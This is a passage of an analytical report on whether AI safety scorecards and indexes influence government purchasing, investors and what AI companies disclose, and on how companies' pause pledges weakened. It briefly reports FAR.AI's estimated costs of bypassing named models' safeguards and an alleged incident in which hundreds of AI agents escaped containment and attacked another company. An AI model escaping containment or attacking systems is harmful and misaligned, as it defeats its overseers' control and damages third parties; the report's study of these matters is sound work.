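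The two methods also put pressure on different companies. When safety is pass or fail, D has the strongest reason to improve, because it would win if it could add two practices for less than $200,000. A, B and C gain nothing by adding more. When safety earns points, C is 3.5 points behind A and could overtake it by adding a single practice without raising its price. If the cheapest practice to add is publishing a policy, the agency would give a million-dollar contract to C instead of A because C published a document. A could then regain the lead by adding its tenth practice, which would improve safety only if that practice were useful.

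How much safety scores affect the award depends on the weight the buyer gives them. In this tender, A wins only if safety accounts for more than about 43 percent of the total. At 30 percent, C wins with 88 points to A's 81. A government could include safety among its award criteria, announce that it rewards responsible companies, and still give nearly every contract to the cheapest acceptable bidder.

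An agency that used the AI Safety Index as a factor in awarding a contract would have further problems. The grade covers a company's general conduct, including its attitude to legislation and its plans for AI far beyond anything the agency is buying. The experts also weigh the indicators privately, so a losing bidder would probably object that it couldn't have known in advance how to earn a better grade. An agency could more easily defend its own list, even one that borrowed items from the Index.

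### Which method American agencies may use

Federal rules discourage pass-or-fail buying for much AI-related work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, civilian agencies may use it only if they can describe their minimum requirements clearly, expect little or no value from a bid that exceeds them, and need little or no subjective judgement to compare bids. They must also avoid it as far as practicable for contracts that mainly concern information technology or cybersecurity services.

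Those conditions are a fair test of when a minimum standard is enough. A government gains little from buying printer paper that is much better than it needs. AI safeguards are different, because extra protection against misuse is usually valuable and experts do not fully agree on how to describe a sufficient level. The rules therefore favour a tradeoff, in which bidders compete on quality as well as price. But they do not require safety to be one of the qualities, so an agency could compare bids on speed and accuracy and treat safety as a minimum requirement or omit it.

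The defence department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* cites a 2016 law that allows the department to use the pass-or-fail method only if officials can describe the minimum requirements clearly and comprehensively, among other conditions.

The council in charge of the regulation is rewriting all of it, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, a September 2026 analysis by the law firm Wiley. Almost every agency already works from interim texts that the council began to issue in 2025. On 18 September 2026, the council formally proposed its new rules for choosing between bids. It took comments until 19 October and gave no date for the final version. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15*, by Nash and Cibinic, compares the old and new texts. The new one keeps both existing methods and adds a third, in which the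 agency looks first for the bid with the highest technical rating. If safety were part of that rating, the new method would come closer to a pure ranking than either of the others.

Agencies can also buy commercial products through simpler procedures elsewhere in the regulation. An ordinary AI subscription may well be bought this way, without a formal comparison of bids.

### FAR.AI's proposal for a purchasing requirement

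FAR.AI has suggested that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a reliable way around a model's safeguards at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one, if one exists, at more than $14,000.

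The standard has strong points as a pass-or-fail requirement: it applies to the model a government would be buying, and developers already use all the defences it contains. But it could exclude a large part of the market at first. If the two weaker models failed, a government choosing among these four would have only two suppliers left and less power to bargain over price. The exclusion might be brief, since FAR.AI says known defences would close the gaps it found.

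The dollar figures would work less well as competitive scores. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for both of the strongest models, so it cannot show which is better. The figures are also for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert might spend less. A buyer could use them to reject a model that can be broken with a $58 attack, but would have no good reason to score a $14,000 model exactly twice as high as a $7,000 one.

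FAR.AI plans to keep raising the standard, so contracts would also have to specify a version. A supplier needs to know whether it must meet only the version in force when it bids or every later version too.

### The defence department and Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic, which the Index ranks first on safety, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. AFP also reported that the Pentagon had banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety.

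The Pentagon dispute is good evidence about how one unusual customer responds to one kind of restriction, but it does not establish that buyers punish safety in general. The Pentagon objected to restrictions on what it could do with the model. Most scorecards cover different protections, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or preventing its theft, which a defence department would presumably welcome. A hospital or a school might also see a supplier's refusal to allow surveillance as a reason to buy.

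Anthropic had not refused all military work. AFP cited media reports that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and the institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements". The Pentagon objected to the limits Anthropic kept, while the reviewers thought it kept too few. No policy would have satisfied both, and the Pentagon had far more money to offer.

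Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue to keep a restriction, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy that requires no sacrifice. Anthropic is unlikely to have refused for the sake of its grade, because the institute added its indicator on military use only in the July 2026 edition, after the refusal.

### Investors and insurers

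Investors had their most prominent chance to respond to safety concerns about an AI company in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. The day before, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking, which has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter, so the newsletter is not a neutral source on these events.

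The warning did not prevent the sale, but it is hard to conclude more than that. Investors may have ignored safety, or they may have decided that Anthropic was still the most careful company in a risky industry, as its grade would suggest. They may also have thought that the danger was real but would mostly harm other people. Any of these is consistent with a very high price. The statement also appeared too late to influence most of the work that goes into a sale of this size.

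The sale provides no evidence that a safety score affected what anyone paid. To show an effect, a researcher would need to see the share price move when a grade changed, but Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when any of the Index's four editions came out. Shares in large technology groups are not much more useful. Google DeepMind is only one part of Alphabet, so the effect of a change in its grade would be hard to separate from the effect of news about advertising and Alphabet's other businesses. The institute publishes the Index twice a year, so the next edition could offer the first clear chance to compare a new grade for Anthropic with its share price. Even then, a price movement at one company on one day would be weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons.

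The press occasionally mentions grades and share prices together. Fortune illustrated its December 2025 article with a picture of Mark Zuckerberg and a caption about the "lousy year" Meta's stock had been having. The article gives no reason to think that investors were reacting to Meta's bad grade, though a hurried reader might connect the two.

Shareholders can use a scorecard without selling their shares. They could ask a company at its annual meeting why it has no whistleblowing policy when its rivals do, and a published table makes that question easy to write. They could also compare a company's safety framework with the risks the company describes in its securities filings. These uses would probably push companies toward disclosure more than toward investment.

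Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer might refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, which would make the safeguard a minimum requirement, or charge less for a better score, which would encourage companies to compete. To set a sensible price, it would need to know whether companies with low scores cause more or larger claims, and nine companies and four editions of an index provide very little evidence of that. A test of a particular defence might be more useful to an insurer than an overall grade, for much the same reasons as for a government buyer.

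### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the press because anyone can read the coverage. Journalists plainly used the Index to compare companies, although a handful of articles cannot show how common each kind of headline is. The companies' public replies contain almost no evidence about whether the coverage embarrassed managers enough to change their plans.

There is good evidence of how a safety score could affect a contract and of what one trade publication advises, but no buyer's decision can be shown to have depended on a score. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about terms of use. The evidence for investors is weaker still, since it consists of one share sale with several possible explanations.

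Buyers are probably the easiest of the three to study further. When an American agency uses the tradeoff process to pay more for a better bid, it has to record its reasons in the contract file. If an agency ever pays more for an AI supplier partly because of its safety score, the file should include the score, the price difference and why the agency thought the difference was worth paying.

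## The record of what companies disclose

Even if few buyers act on safety scores, companies may publish more because someone is scoring them. The best repeated measurement of what they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have issued three times since October 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can build other products on.) The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as the size of its training data or how it enforces its rules for users. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, hoped from the start that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

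Most of the indicators have little to do with safety. Some overlap with the safety scorecards, such as whether a company tests a model for risks before release and how it protects the model from theft. But a company that is careful about safety could still score badly by keeping commercial secrets.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
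| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, a search for the other six | 41 | 95 | 14 |

In July 2026, the official page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still showed the December 2025 edition as the latest.

### Why scores rose in 2024

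For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept all 100 indicators but asked 19 companies to report on each one, and 14 agreed. They found that the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. This accounts for about two-thirds of the 21-point rise in the average score. The average for the eight companies scored in both editions rose by 19 points, so changes in which companies took part explain only about two points of the rise.

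The rest may include information that the 2023 search missed. When the researchers tried an AI search tool on six companies in 2025, it found material they had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company.

Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, issued its first model card, a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Other points required little disclosure. Companies' scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17 to 50 percent of the available points, largely because more companies reported that they used no outside workers. OpenAI gained one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate.

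The 2024 results also allow a rough test of whether a public score makes a company disclose more later. Eight companies already had a score from 2023 and six did not. If embarrassment over the old scores had driven the rise, the eight should have scored much higher than the newcomers, but the gap was only about one point. Two things weaken the test. The newcomers could read the 2023 criteria before they reported, and three of the six had released open models, whose makers tend to score higher, compared with three of the eight. Still, the small gap suggests that the request for a report mattered more than the earlier score.

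Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. Buyers may therefore have some influence on disclosure even though no known contract has depended on a safety score.

### Why the average fell in 2025

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, but only seven sent reports. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies themselves.

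| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the results with a headline that is stronger than the averages justify, though the article acknowledges that the criteria had changed. Much of the fall comes from a change in membership. Five companies that averaged about 63 points in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers averaged 21.5. Following the average through each change separates the effects:

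| Group | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies scored in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine of them that returned, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from a change in which companies were scored, and only 6 from lower scores at the companies scored both times. Wan and colleagues list losses at six of those companies, of 2, 5, 6, 14, 29 and 37 points, which average 15.5. That average overstates the decline across the whole group, because the list leaves out a 9-point loss at AI21 Labs and gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer.

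Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier. A company that didn't know how much energy its training had used could now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that did know. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the new criteria would help separate the effect of stricter marking from that of reduced openness, at least on subjects the old reports covered.

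Anthropic's and Mistral's scores are also harder to interpret because both companies sent their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that left the reports to the researchers scored about half as much as those that sent their own. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in disclosure. On six items that a company can only satisfy by publishing something anyone can find, such as a change log, the companies that sent reports averaged 4.6 points and the rest 3.5. But the gap was much wider on subjects such as training data and computing power, where a company's report may be the only place the information appears.

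### Information that companies withdrew

Some companies became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took about 6 × 10²³ calculations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it gave no such figures for its newer model and referred readers to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped giving the size of its training data.

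AI21 Labs first published the carbon figure during the 2024 scoring. The company sent the researchers another report in 2025, but they could not get it to disclose the figure again. The omission had little effect on its standing, since it still came third with 66 points. Writer, by contrast, reported its computing and energy use again in 2025, so companies do sometimes keep disclosing information they first published for a scorer.

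Wan and colleagues found other examples at larger companies. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier, and its documentation for o3 gave much less detail than its documentation for GPT-4 about how it deals with users who break its rules. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

A lower mark on the same question does not always mean that readers know less. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 chips for training. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million hours of use, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial withdrawal, though someone estimating total computing power might find the hours more useful. Mistral lost a point because the researchers scored an openly released model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so the drop reflects a change in what it sells as well as in what it discloses.

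### The large companies in the middle

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. The earlier scores fit this fairly well. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five narrowed from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon rose from the bottom and Meta fell from the top.

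The five companies also have similar products, legal risks and commercial secrets, so they might have ended up close together without caring how they ranked. Not every prominent company avoids the bottom, either. xAI sent no report, tied for last and showed little concern about it.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. The researchers grouped them with Amazon, and the four companies averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from. IBM uses this concern in its advertising.

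IBM may also have less to lose by being open. It revealed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, a small sum in this industry. Companies disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most to train. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but OpenAI or Google might give up more by doing so.

### Answers to the AI Safety Index survey

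The Future of Life Institute announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part in its AI Safety Index survey "for the first time". This may have meant that no earlier edition had as many as five participants. xAI was not a newcomer, because the institute reported in its July 2026 edition that xAI had just failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

The Future of Life Institute's survey gives outsiders more information about companies, because the institute publishes their answers. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal one in the survey. The institute then gave it 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of that policy, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which have both published theirs. However, a company that can earn most of these marks by answering questions has less reason to publish the policy itself, which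 employees and job applicants would be more likely to find than the survey answers.

Meta told the institute that it was writing new procedures for staff to report AI risks. According to the institute's summary, the procedures will cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta's lawyers were probably working from the law rather than the Index, even though the company disclosed the plan through the Index's survey.

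### Documents published after a low grade

If low grades lead companies to publish documents, the documents should appear soon after the grades. The first AI Safety Index came out in December 2024, and the July 2026 edition gives dates for several of the documents it scores.

| What the company published | Date | Other events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's description of how its models should behave | May 2023 | Neither index existed |
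| OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec | May 2024 | The Safety Index did not exist |
| Anthropic's system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot | August 2024 | The Safety Index did not exist |
| OpenAI's whistleblowing policy | By October 2024 | A campaign for a "right to warn" had begun in June |
| xAI's system prompts | May 2025 | Unauthorised changes to its chatbot's prompt in February and May |
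| Current versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's whistleblowing policies | January to March 2026 | SB 53 had applied since 1 January |

The date for OpenAI's first public policy comes from the file name of an early copy. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.3, so earlier versions existed, but the date of the current version does not show when the company first published a policy.

The first four documents came before the Safety Index, so they cannot be reactions to it. xAI acted after its chatbot made racially charged statements. A year later, its promise to keep the prompts up to date looked weak, because the institute found that the latest update was from December 2025. The two most recent whistleblowing policies could be responses to the Index, but the new California law is at least as good an explanation.

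Publishing a whistleblowing policy is among the easiest ways to gain marks on the scorecard, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so by June 2026. The other seven companies were still losing marks that a few pages of text could have earned them, which suggests that improving their grades was not a high priority.

The timing of safety frameworks doesn't show whether companies published them because they were being graded or because they had promised to, since the deadline that Meta and xAI accepted at Seoul fell so soon after the first Safety Index. Comparing companies is more useful. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index, seven signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those have a framework. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have none. All nine were facing grades, so the promise seems to explain the difference better. With so few companies, though, chance alone would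 produce this pattern one time in six.

Meta is one promising example of the Index influencing a company. Meta had lost marks for not publishing a description of how its models should behave, and its new framework commits it to publish one, though it had not done so by June 2026. The EU Code asks companies to give such a description to the regulator, but Meta declined to sign it, so the Code is a less likely cause than it would be at other companies. However, two of Meta's main rivals already publish such documents, and Meta may have been following them instead.

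### Laws, lawsuits, competitors and contact with scorers

European law probably did little to change the 2025 transparency scores. Companies that had signed the EU Code at least in part averaged 45 points, compared with 34 for the rest, but without IBM the signatories' average falls to 38. Wan and colleagues also point out that the Code appeared halfway through their work, before the EU could fine anyone. Bommasani helped lead the Transparency Index and write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down the Code's effect. Wan and colleagues did find some sign of the Code's influence in what companies wrote. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code names, to its safety framework.

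The EU's AI Act could have a larger effect on scores in the next edition, because it requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise. They matched their indicators to the EU's template for the summary, so a rise would not show whether companies were responding to the law or to the scorecard. A better test would be whether companies also disclosed more on subjects the template leaves out, such as what a model cost to build.

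The risk of lawsuits pushes companies to disclose less. In 2024, companies scored better on every subject except access to training data, where their share of the points fell from 20 to 7 percent. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the drop to the legal risk of revealing data that may include copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic later settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The scorers asked about training data just as they asked about the other subjects, so the fear of being sued seems to have outweighed any pressure from the scoring.

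Competition also discourages companies from disclosing information about computing power. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help rivals work out its methods. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. These reasons are plausible, but they also make convenient excuses, and outsiders cannot easily tell when secrecy is justified.

Of the ways scoring might increase disclosure, direct contact between scorers and companies has the best evidence. In 2025, the researchers sent each company a provisional score and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average. The criteria and the companies stayed the same, and the exchange took only about two months. EU rules began to apply during those months, but they required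 little public disclosure. Some of the increase came from correcting the scorers' oversights, and a few points came from more consistent marking. Much of the rest probably came from researchers telling company staff exactly what was missing.

Researchers' requests for information before they publish a score affect companies differently from public embarrassment, which is what people usually mean by the power of rankings. A staff member who wants the company to be more open can use a specific request to persuade colleagues, and answering it may involve lawyers, engineers and executives. The coming score probably makes the request more urgent, but the record doesn't show how much companies would have disclosed if the researchers had asked the same questions without planning to rank them.

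### Which predictions the record fits

Good evidence supports the prediction that companies will disclose more about scored items, but nobody counted what they disclosed about similar unscored ones. Protection against theft is a suggestive example. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such protection at 11 of the 16 companies they studied up to the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to new disclosures that their own scoring prompted. The two studies used different criteria and different companies, so the real improvement could be smaller or larger than it looks.

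The new indicators allow a proper test of the prediction. Nine of the questions appeared in earlier editions, and 55 were new. If scoring works, a company should have improved more on the familiar subjects than on comparable new ones, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions.

Low-scoring companies have also raised their scores, as the theories predict, but the leaders' scores have fallen. Of the six companies in all three editions, the two that scored lowest in 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs, had gained 27 and 41 points by 2025. The two that scored highest, OpenAI and Meta, had lost 13 and 23. Low scorers had the most to gain from improving, but some of this movement would have happened by chance. Reactivity alone would not explain why Meta let its score fall so far.

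The easiest prediction to confirm is that companies will fit their wording to the rubric. In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format. The copying did no obvious harm, because IBM also supplied the requested figures. A standard format makes answers easier to compare, and is a problem only when a company can earn the point by using the right phrases without disclosing anything new.

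None of these disclosures can show whether companies neglected safety work that nobody scores.

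## The record of safety commitments and spending

Scoring's effect on safety work is harder to determine than its effect on what companies publish. A researcher would want to know how many people each company employs on safety, how much computing power those people get, what the company lets outsiders test, and what it has promised to do if a model becomes dangerous. Companies publish their promises and describe some of the outside tests. They rarely give figures for staff or computing power, and the few they have given are hard to compare.

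### Staff, computing power and money

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* made an unusually specific pledge to give a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The pledge was less generous than it sounds because OpenAI was still buying chips. If its capacity grew tenfold, the same amount of computing power would be only 2 percent of the total. In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received its share, citing people who knew its work. The first AI Safety Index came out seven months later, so it could not have influenced the pledge or its failure.

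| Date | What became public | What outsiders would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its existing computing power | How much the team used |
| October 2023 | A fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors | How much each company gave |
| August 2024 | Growth in Google DeepMind's main team for long-term AI safety, by 39 percent in 2023 and 37 percent so far in 2024 | How many people it started with |
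| September 2026 | OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | How long it lasted and what it cost |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | What it cost |

These are one-off announcements, and no leading company is known to publish a yearly figure that a researcher could compare before and after the company was graded.

The table includes the two delays because a company that holds back a model also delays the income from it, which can cost more than a large safety team. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). An alleged incident in July is a more obvious explanation for the pause than a C in the Index. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI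 in November, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped containment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for more than two days. Anthropic's stated reason for its delay was concern about AI that speeds up its own development, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

### How the pause pledges changed

Safety commitments are easier to track than safety spending because companies publish successive versions of their safety frameworks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

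Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, made the commitment conditional. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model only in some circumstances, and defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

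| Anthropic's position when it has, or will soon have, such a model | Its promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic is at least as careful as they are |
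| Competitors are close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all of them are careful | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the cases that neither promise covers, and it may well describe the usual situation. The leading companies are close together, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. If it goes ahead when risk is high, partly because rivals would do so anyway, it has to explain its reasoning in a public report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its separate oversight body. These are real checks, but Anthropic's own institutions apply them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix on competitors on its contents page.

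OpenAI made its requirements depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

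On paper, OpenAI's provision is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can use its provision only after a rival releases something, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses unless Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. Anthropic is more candid in its text about how little one company can promise on its own. Nobody knows which company would hold back longer in practice.

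The AI Safety Index reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges. The Future of Life Institute advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, and its reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text contains no such plan, but it would permit Anthropic to proceed with a model it considered risky if its rivals were doing the same.

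### The causes Anthropic gave

In the long explanation it published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blames the science, the politics and the difficulty of acting alone, and does not mention outside grades.

The danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

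Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments came to care more about growth and competitiveness. Anthropic also decided that it might not be able to meet its own higher standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable spy agencies is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

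Anthropic adds in the policy itself that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, because the careless ones would then set the pace. This is a respectable argument, and METR allowed for the problem when it first proposed such frameworks in 2023. It is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Any developer can make it, including a careless one, and it is most tempting when a pause would cost the most. Outsiders can't tell from the text how much Anthropic was influenced by the argument and how much by the cost of pausing.

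Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A scorer who counts headings might have rated the easy version higher than the honest one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, with reservations, favours admitting limits, because a company gains little by leaving promises in its policy that it won't honour. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's provision is older than Anthropic's, so Anthropic's example cannot explain it.

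### What the old commitments did to incentives

The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting has said that the earlier policy put heavy pressure on staff to find that a model was below the higher thresholds or that its safeguards were adequate. If Anthropic had declared a model past one of those thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. This account resembles what the theories of measurement predict. The employee does not think anyone reached an unreasonable conclusion, but felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

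The policy also affected which safety work got done. It emphasised stopping thieves from copying a model, and the company put a lot of effort into a few measures to prevent this, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The same employee worries that, as a result, the many small improvements that make up ordinary security got too little attention. This is probably the closest available thing to inside evidence that a measured task can crowd out an unmeasured one. But the measure was Anthropic's own policy, not an outsider's scorecard, and the employee was arguing for a change.

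Anthropic had faced a smaller version of the problem before. It used to run a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one forced teams to prioritize frequent testing.

The old policy had good effects too. To meet the policy's standard for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The employee who led the rewrite of the policy believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without the old version. In the employee's view, the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public promise gave them a common goal. The employee is less sure that the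 result was worth all the effort.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic tries to keep this pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals against which it will "openly grade" its progress. One goal is to become better at finding faults in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty. Another is to keep central records of all its critical AI development. The goals are not binding, and the roadmap is in effect a scorecard that Anthropic both writes and marks. But most of the goals concern protections, and a company has fewer excuses for missing a goal it chose freely than for doing badly on somebody else's list.

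### The race to the top, step by step

Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. Scorers often hope for the same thing. The argument needs four steps:

1. A company adopts a better practice, and its rivals can see it.
2. Customers, staff or governments reward the company for it.
3. Rivals copy the practice to get the same reward.
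4. The copies protect people about as well as the original.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's. Anthropic counts this as a success, along with the later rules in California, New York and Europe that require such documents. But both rivals were already working on frameworks by October 2023, so some of this may be several companies acting on the same idea at once. Governments also gave a kind of reward to companies that already had frameworks, because those companies had less work to do when the law required every large developer to write one.

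It is less clear that the copied frameworks protect anyone. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks than before, and linked this to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. It also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Over the same period, four of the five companies weakened their pledges to pause.

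Classifiers are a better test because they provide protection directly. Anthropic reports that some other companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons, but it doesn't name the companies or give dates. A company might also install one simply to avoid helping a terrorist, rather than to copy a competitor. Still, this kind of copying would support the argument, and outsiders can check for it by attacking the models, as FAR.AI did.

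Pause pledges are the clearest evidence against the argument that competition strengthens safety commitments. Anthropic's promise to pause was public and was the most demanding part of its policy, but no customer is known to have paid more because of it. As models came closer to the thresholds, the leading companies' promises became weaker and more alike. The argument can explain this weakening equally well, since a company can see that a rival dropped an expensive commitment without suffering for it, and do the same.

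The Index did little to stop this. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat but still gave the company's framework the highest grade of the nine. If all the leaders retreat together, none of them loses its place in the ranking. Their absolute grades could still fall, at least in principle, but a company in first place would face little pressure to explain a lower grade unless the drop was large.

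Anthropic's own rules also commit it to a limited race to the top. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Anthropic can only apply this clause if it knows what its competitors do, so it has a practical reason to want them to disclose more.

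The employee who led the rewriting now expects less from competition over the wording of policies, and thinks instead that a company's committed staff do something useful and competitors then feel pressure to match the visible parts. That seems more realistic than the original view, but whether companies match the parts outsiders can't see still depends on their own conscience.

### Evaluators inside the companies

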